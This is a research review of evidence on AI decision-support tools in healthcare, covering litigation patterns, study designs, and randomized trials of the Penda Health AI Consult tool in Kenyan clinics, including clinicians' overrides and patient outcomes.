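*Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) looked for wider patterns in 31 US entries from public databases, 12 about legal cases and 19 about reported harms. The 12 legal entries cover only ten lawsuits, because the suits against UnitedHealth and Cigna each appear twice. Patients or their advocates sued state governments in four of the ten and insurers in another four. Humana brought one of the remaining two, so that suit is not a patient's challenge.

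The clearest results came from suits against states that had used algorithms to allocate benefits, such as care for people with disabilities, and had cut what some people received. Judges ordered the states to stop using the algorithms and return to their earlier methods. Insurers' tools generally stayed in use for longer. Mansi and Riedl conclude that giving doctors better explanations will not be enough to protect patients, since many harmful decisions come from organisations that doctors don't control. Their cases support this well. Explaining an algorithm's output to a doctor can't help a patient whose insurer uses a different algorithm to overrule that doctor.

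None of the 31 entries involved a claim against a physician for a decision made with AI. This doesn't show that such decisions rarely harm patients, because Mansi and Riedl searched only for disputes that had become public and did not intend the cases to be representative. A patient who never learns that software influenced a diagnosis is also unlikely to complain about the software or sue over it.

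## Which clinical settings have been studied, and do the findings hold in practice?

Researchers have tested explanations mostly on stored images and written cases, whereas lawsuits and insurance appeals involve real patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies from 2015 to 2025 of people and AI working together on health care tasks. The review counts some studies under more than one task.

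| Task | Studies (of 140) | What researchers usually measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis from images and other tests | 88 | Accuracy |
| Choosing or planning treatment | 26 | A mixture, including changes in decisions and clinicians' opinions |
| Screening and triage | 20 | Speed, detection and use of resources |
| Documentation and administration | 11 | Ease of use and time saved |

About 86% of the studies reported a positive result, but that could mean that users liked the tool. Only four of the 26 treatment studies judged success by patient outcomes, and only 11 of the 140 studies focused on putting AI into routine use. Eleven papers recommended ways to contest or override the AI. Strong and colleagues found that researchers often discuss accountability and safety but rarely test them.

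The evidence on explanations and challenges follows a similar pattern.

| Setting | AI output | Participants | Design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiology and hospital medicine | Diagnosis from an X-ray or scan | Radiologists, other physicians, some nurse practitioners | Stored images and written cases |
| Dermatology | Diagnosis from a photograph; answers with citations | Dermatologists, primary care physicians, laypeople | Photographs and exam-style questions |
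| Obstetrics | Age of a fetus | Mostly sonographers | Stored scans |
| Intensive care | Doses; warnings of deterioration | Mostly doctors, a few nurses | Mostly written cases; a simulated bedside |
| Surgery | Advice on blood products | Surgeons and physicians | Written cases |
| Psychiatry | Choice of antidepressant; follow-up reports | Mostly psychiatrists | Hypothetical patients and past data |
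| Online mental health care | Most likely of four conditions | Psychologists | Synthetic records |
| Dentistry | Type of mouth lesion | Dental specialists | Stored images |
| General medicine | Diagnosis and next steps | Physicians | Written cases based on real patients |
| Primary care in Kenya | Warnings about possible mistakes | Clinical officers | Live care |

Few of these experiments included nurses, and those that did usually included doctors too. Emergency physicians read some of the chest X-rays, but not in an emergency department. Live studies of emergency care exist, but the examples Strong and colleagues give measured outcomes such as how quickly stroke patients reached another hospital, not whether doctors caught the AI's mistakes. Several of the largest experiments recruited only in the United States.

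Very little of this evidence comes from poorer countries, although a pilot in Uganda may add some. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* reports that an AI system assessed people with fever for four months while village health workers made their own assessments without seeing its output. The workers will see the output in the next phase, and researchers can use the earlier assessments as a baseline. The organisers report very high agreement between the workers and the AI but have published no figures. If agreement is that high, the next phase will contain few disagreements, which researchers need to learn whether workers can resist wrong advice.

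### What written cases leave out

In *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025) report an experiment comparing two screen designs, and criticise the experiment itself. Ten dental specialists looked at images of mouth lesions and made an initial diagnosis of cancer, ulcer or injury. They then saw the AI's diagnosis with a heat map and a chart comparing the case with similar ones. One design showed everything at once, while the other revealed it in stages to make people think.

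Revealing it in stages seemed to have the opposite effect. The weight of advice rose from 0.10 to 0.14, and one participant said that this version seemed to have "a machine that thinks". With ten participants, the rise could easily be due to chance.

The interviews were more informative. One senior clinician said, "We don't actually work this way," and would also consider the patient's age and whether they smoked or wore braces. Participants said they would use such a tool mainly for difficult cases, not for one image after another. In a clinic, they could also think about a case for longer or ask a colleague, and they would weigh the risk of each mistake, which an accuracy score does not measure.

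These omissions could bias results in different directions. So could differences between experiments and practice in how often the AI is wrong, how busy clinicians are, and whether anyone will blame them.

| Difference from practice | Probable effect on an experiment's results |
| --- | --- |
| No patient history or examination | Overstates the AI's influence, both good and bad, because clinicians have little else to go on |
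| No time to reflect or ask colleagues | Overstates the harm from wrong advice, because nobody gets a second chance to catch it |
| All errors count equally | Could hide either a benefit or a harm |
| AI is wrong unusually often | Overstates how well clinicians resist each wrong answer, because they stay alert |
| Light workload | Overstates the effect of explanations, because busy clinicians read fewer of them |
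| No liability | Could go either way |

These are reasoned guesses, since the mouth lesion study did not measure any of the biases. The rarity of errors in practice may be the most important. In many of the experiments on bad advice, the AI was wrong in between a sixth and a third of cases, whereas reviewers in the Kenyan trial described below considered about 4% of the advice in serious alerts unsafe or inappropriate. A clinician who has seen twenty good alerts in a row may not check the next one carefully. However, Turchi and colleagues cite research suggesting that making many decisions in quick succession, as people do in experiments, can make them complacent, which would lead experiments to overstate the problem.

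The effect of liability is equally hard to predict. According to thirteen papers in the review by Strong and colleagues, the clinician remains responsible for the decision. A clinician who expects to be blamed for following bad advice has a reason to check it, but may expect even more blame for ignoring a recorded warning if the patient then gets worse, which is a reason to follow it.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

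The most detailed evidence from live care concerns AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and are not doctors, see most of the patients. AI Consult sends the officers' notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o and shows the officers the model's advice.

In the first version of the tool, introduced in 2024, clinicians pressed a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) drew on 258,106 visits and interviews with staff. Clinicians used the tool in 4% of visits at the start and 47% eight months later. They chose a short summary in 61% of uses and a longer version, with more reasoning and a teaching point, in 15%. Because the formats were not assigned at random, the study does not show which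 led to better decisions.

Clinicians gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 31% of the tool's responses, and 99.5% of these ratings were positive. They were more critical in interviews. Some skipped the tool when a case seemed simple. Others complained that it recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya or mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

Despite the high ratings, clinicians often didn't act on the advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians used the longer version. In 62% of them, the advice led to no change in the notes. The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians followed at least part of it in 67 (58%). In 118 visits, by contrast, the advice reduced a risk already present in the clinician's notes. The researchers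 put this at 22% of the occasions when it could have helped.

Part of the gap between 58% and 22% may reflect clinicians' reluctance to change their plans rather than a preference for harmful advice. Suppose a clinician has already chosen the wrong antibiotic and changes nothing after seeing the AI's advice. That clinician counts as following harmful advice if the AI recommended the antibiotic, but as ignoring helpful advice if the AI recommended against it. The researchers found that many of the most serious cases involved the AI failing to correct a mistake, for instance by recommending a treatment that was already in the notes.

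### Warnings that clinicians could ignore

Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025 so that it checks the notes automatically. A green tick means it found no problem, a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to open, and a red pop-up marks a serious one. The model gives a reason and suggests an action. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert, but can then leave the decision unchanged.

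WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which the reason given in an alert directed a clinician to something she could check for herself. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

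To test the redesigned version, Penda randomly assigned half of its clinicians in 15 clinics to see the alerts. For the other half, the software recorded the alerts without showing them. Korom and colleagues report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) that at first 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts made little difference.

Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who didn't. Showing reasons with the alerts had evidently not been enough. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from coaching, because Penda made several changes at about the same time.

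The log of unresolved alerts records overrides but not the reasons for them. Korom and colleagues point out that a clinician may have missed an alert, seen it without reading it, or read it and disagreed. If the pop-up had asked clinicians to type a reason, Penda could have distinguished these cases. Several complaints about the same kind of alert might also have exposed a faulty instruction.

Clinicians were probably right to disagree with some of the alerts. Independent physicians found no clinically meaningful treatment error in about a third of the sampled visits that ended with a red treatment alert. They did find one in about a third of those that ended with a green one. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing an injection, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Pressing clinicians to clear more red alerts could therefore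 make them give up some sound treatments.

AI Consult seems to have improved recorded care. The physicians judged written records without knowing which clinicians had seen the alerts, and they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that saw them. But clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, which may have made their care look better. A typical visit also took longer with the tool, 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

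### Did patients do better?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a separate trial that focused on patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included death and symptoms that did not clear up.

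| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients analysed | 4,654 | 4,693 |
| Treatment failures | 94 (2.0%) | 102 (2.2%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but this was not statistically significant (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). WEMU reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and one clinic provided 1,088 of the patients in the AI group and 401 of those in the other group.

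The trial was too small to settle the question. With about 100 failures in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 27 failures. If AI Consult prevented one failure in five, the expected difference would be about 19. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

As in the earlier rollout, the written records improved. A panel was more likely to consider the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when clinicians had AI Consult. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in 28.4% of cases.

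That last figure suggests that clinicians missed many chances to improve care, but some may have had good reasons that they didn't record in the notes, such as a patient refusing a test. As with the sepsis advice, counting alerts only as accepted or rejected would miss the many partial responses.

The rollout and the trial both compared the whole tool with no tool. Neither varied the explanations or the ways to challenge the tool's advice, so they can't show whether the reasons in the alerts helped. The results also come from an older model, used in a private network whose clinics already audited their care. A better model might give better advice, but clinicians would still have to act on it for care to improve.

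### When an objection changed the system

Clinicians could override a red alert by leaving it unresolved, but this didn't change the tool. They could also contest an alert in a limited way, because AI Consult runs again whenever a clinician edits an important part of the notes. A clinician who thought an alert was wrong could add the missing fact and get a new assessment. The clinician whose patient was vomiting appears to have tried this without success. The software's log of colours doesn't distinguish contesting an alert this way from accepting its advice, because a red alert may turn yellow or green in both cases.

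Clinicians had more influence as a group. During testing, red alerts appeared too often because the model required a more complete medical history than Penda's clinicians normally recorded, so Penda relaxed that requirement. After the launch, clinicians objected through surveys and online meetings, and Penda adjusted the instructions so that the tool would not call for tests its clinics did not have. These objections changed the advice for later patients, which an override can't do. Korom and colleagues do not report how many objections clinicians made, how many Penda accepted, or how much each change improved care.

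Who decides on such changes also matters. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) discuss AI judges, models that grade another model's output. Clinicians direct the change when they review cases and decide what to fix, but if a team simply keeps whichever version an AI judge scores highest, those scores determine the change, and the system may keep any errors the judge misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that such changes need an independent clinical test.

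This argument is about AI systems, but a similar problem could arise with people. Penda used the model's verdicts to measure its clinicians, who might have learned to get good verdicts from the model instead of improving care. The independent physicians' ratings were a useful check on this, but some of the improvement could still have been only in the notes.

### How clinicians use language models beside older tools

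AI Consult gives advice without being asked, but clinicians using a chatbot have to decide what to ask. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases and interviewed them about chatbots, voice tools and more traditional screens of recommendations.

When clinicians could use the chatbot as they chose, they mostly looked up facts or confirmed what they already thought. They typically skimmed the answer for one confirming detail and moved on. Clinicians who read this way are unlikely to notice a weak argument, even if the model sets it out carefully, so they have little reason to contest it.

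Clinicians engaged more when the researchers presented the model as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note. Visual displays made it easier for them to compare and criticise parts of the reasoning. They disliked language about probabilities and screens that hid information behind several layers. The study varied the form of the explanation but did not measure whether any form led to better decisions, and the cases were not patients under care.

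Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried a more traditional tool, which uses questionnaires to estimate whether a patient needs treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The tool showed them how uncertain each estimate was and which answers counted for and against it. The psychologists liked that the explanations resembled their own reasoning and used familiar kinds of scores.

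The psychologists would trust the tool only for low-risk work, such as preparing to interview a patient, and only if it flagged any risk of suicide. They also wanted continuing evidence of how well it performed. All of them saw the explanations, so the study can't show how much of this trust the explanations produced. It also used synthetic patient records, so it can't show whether the psychologists would have kept to these limits with a full waiting list.
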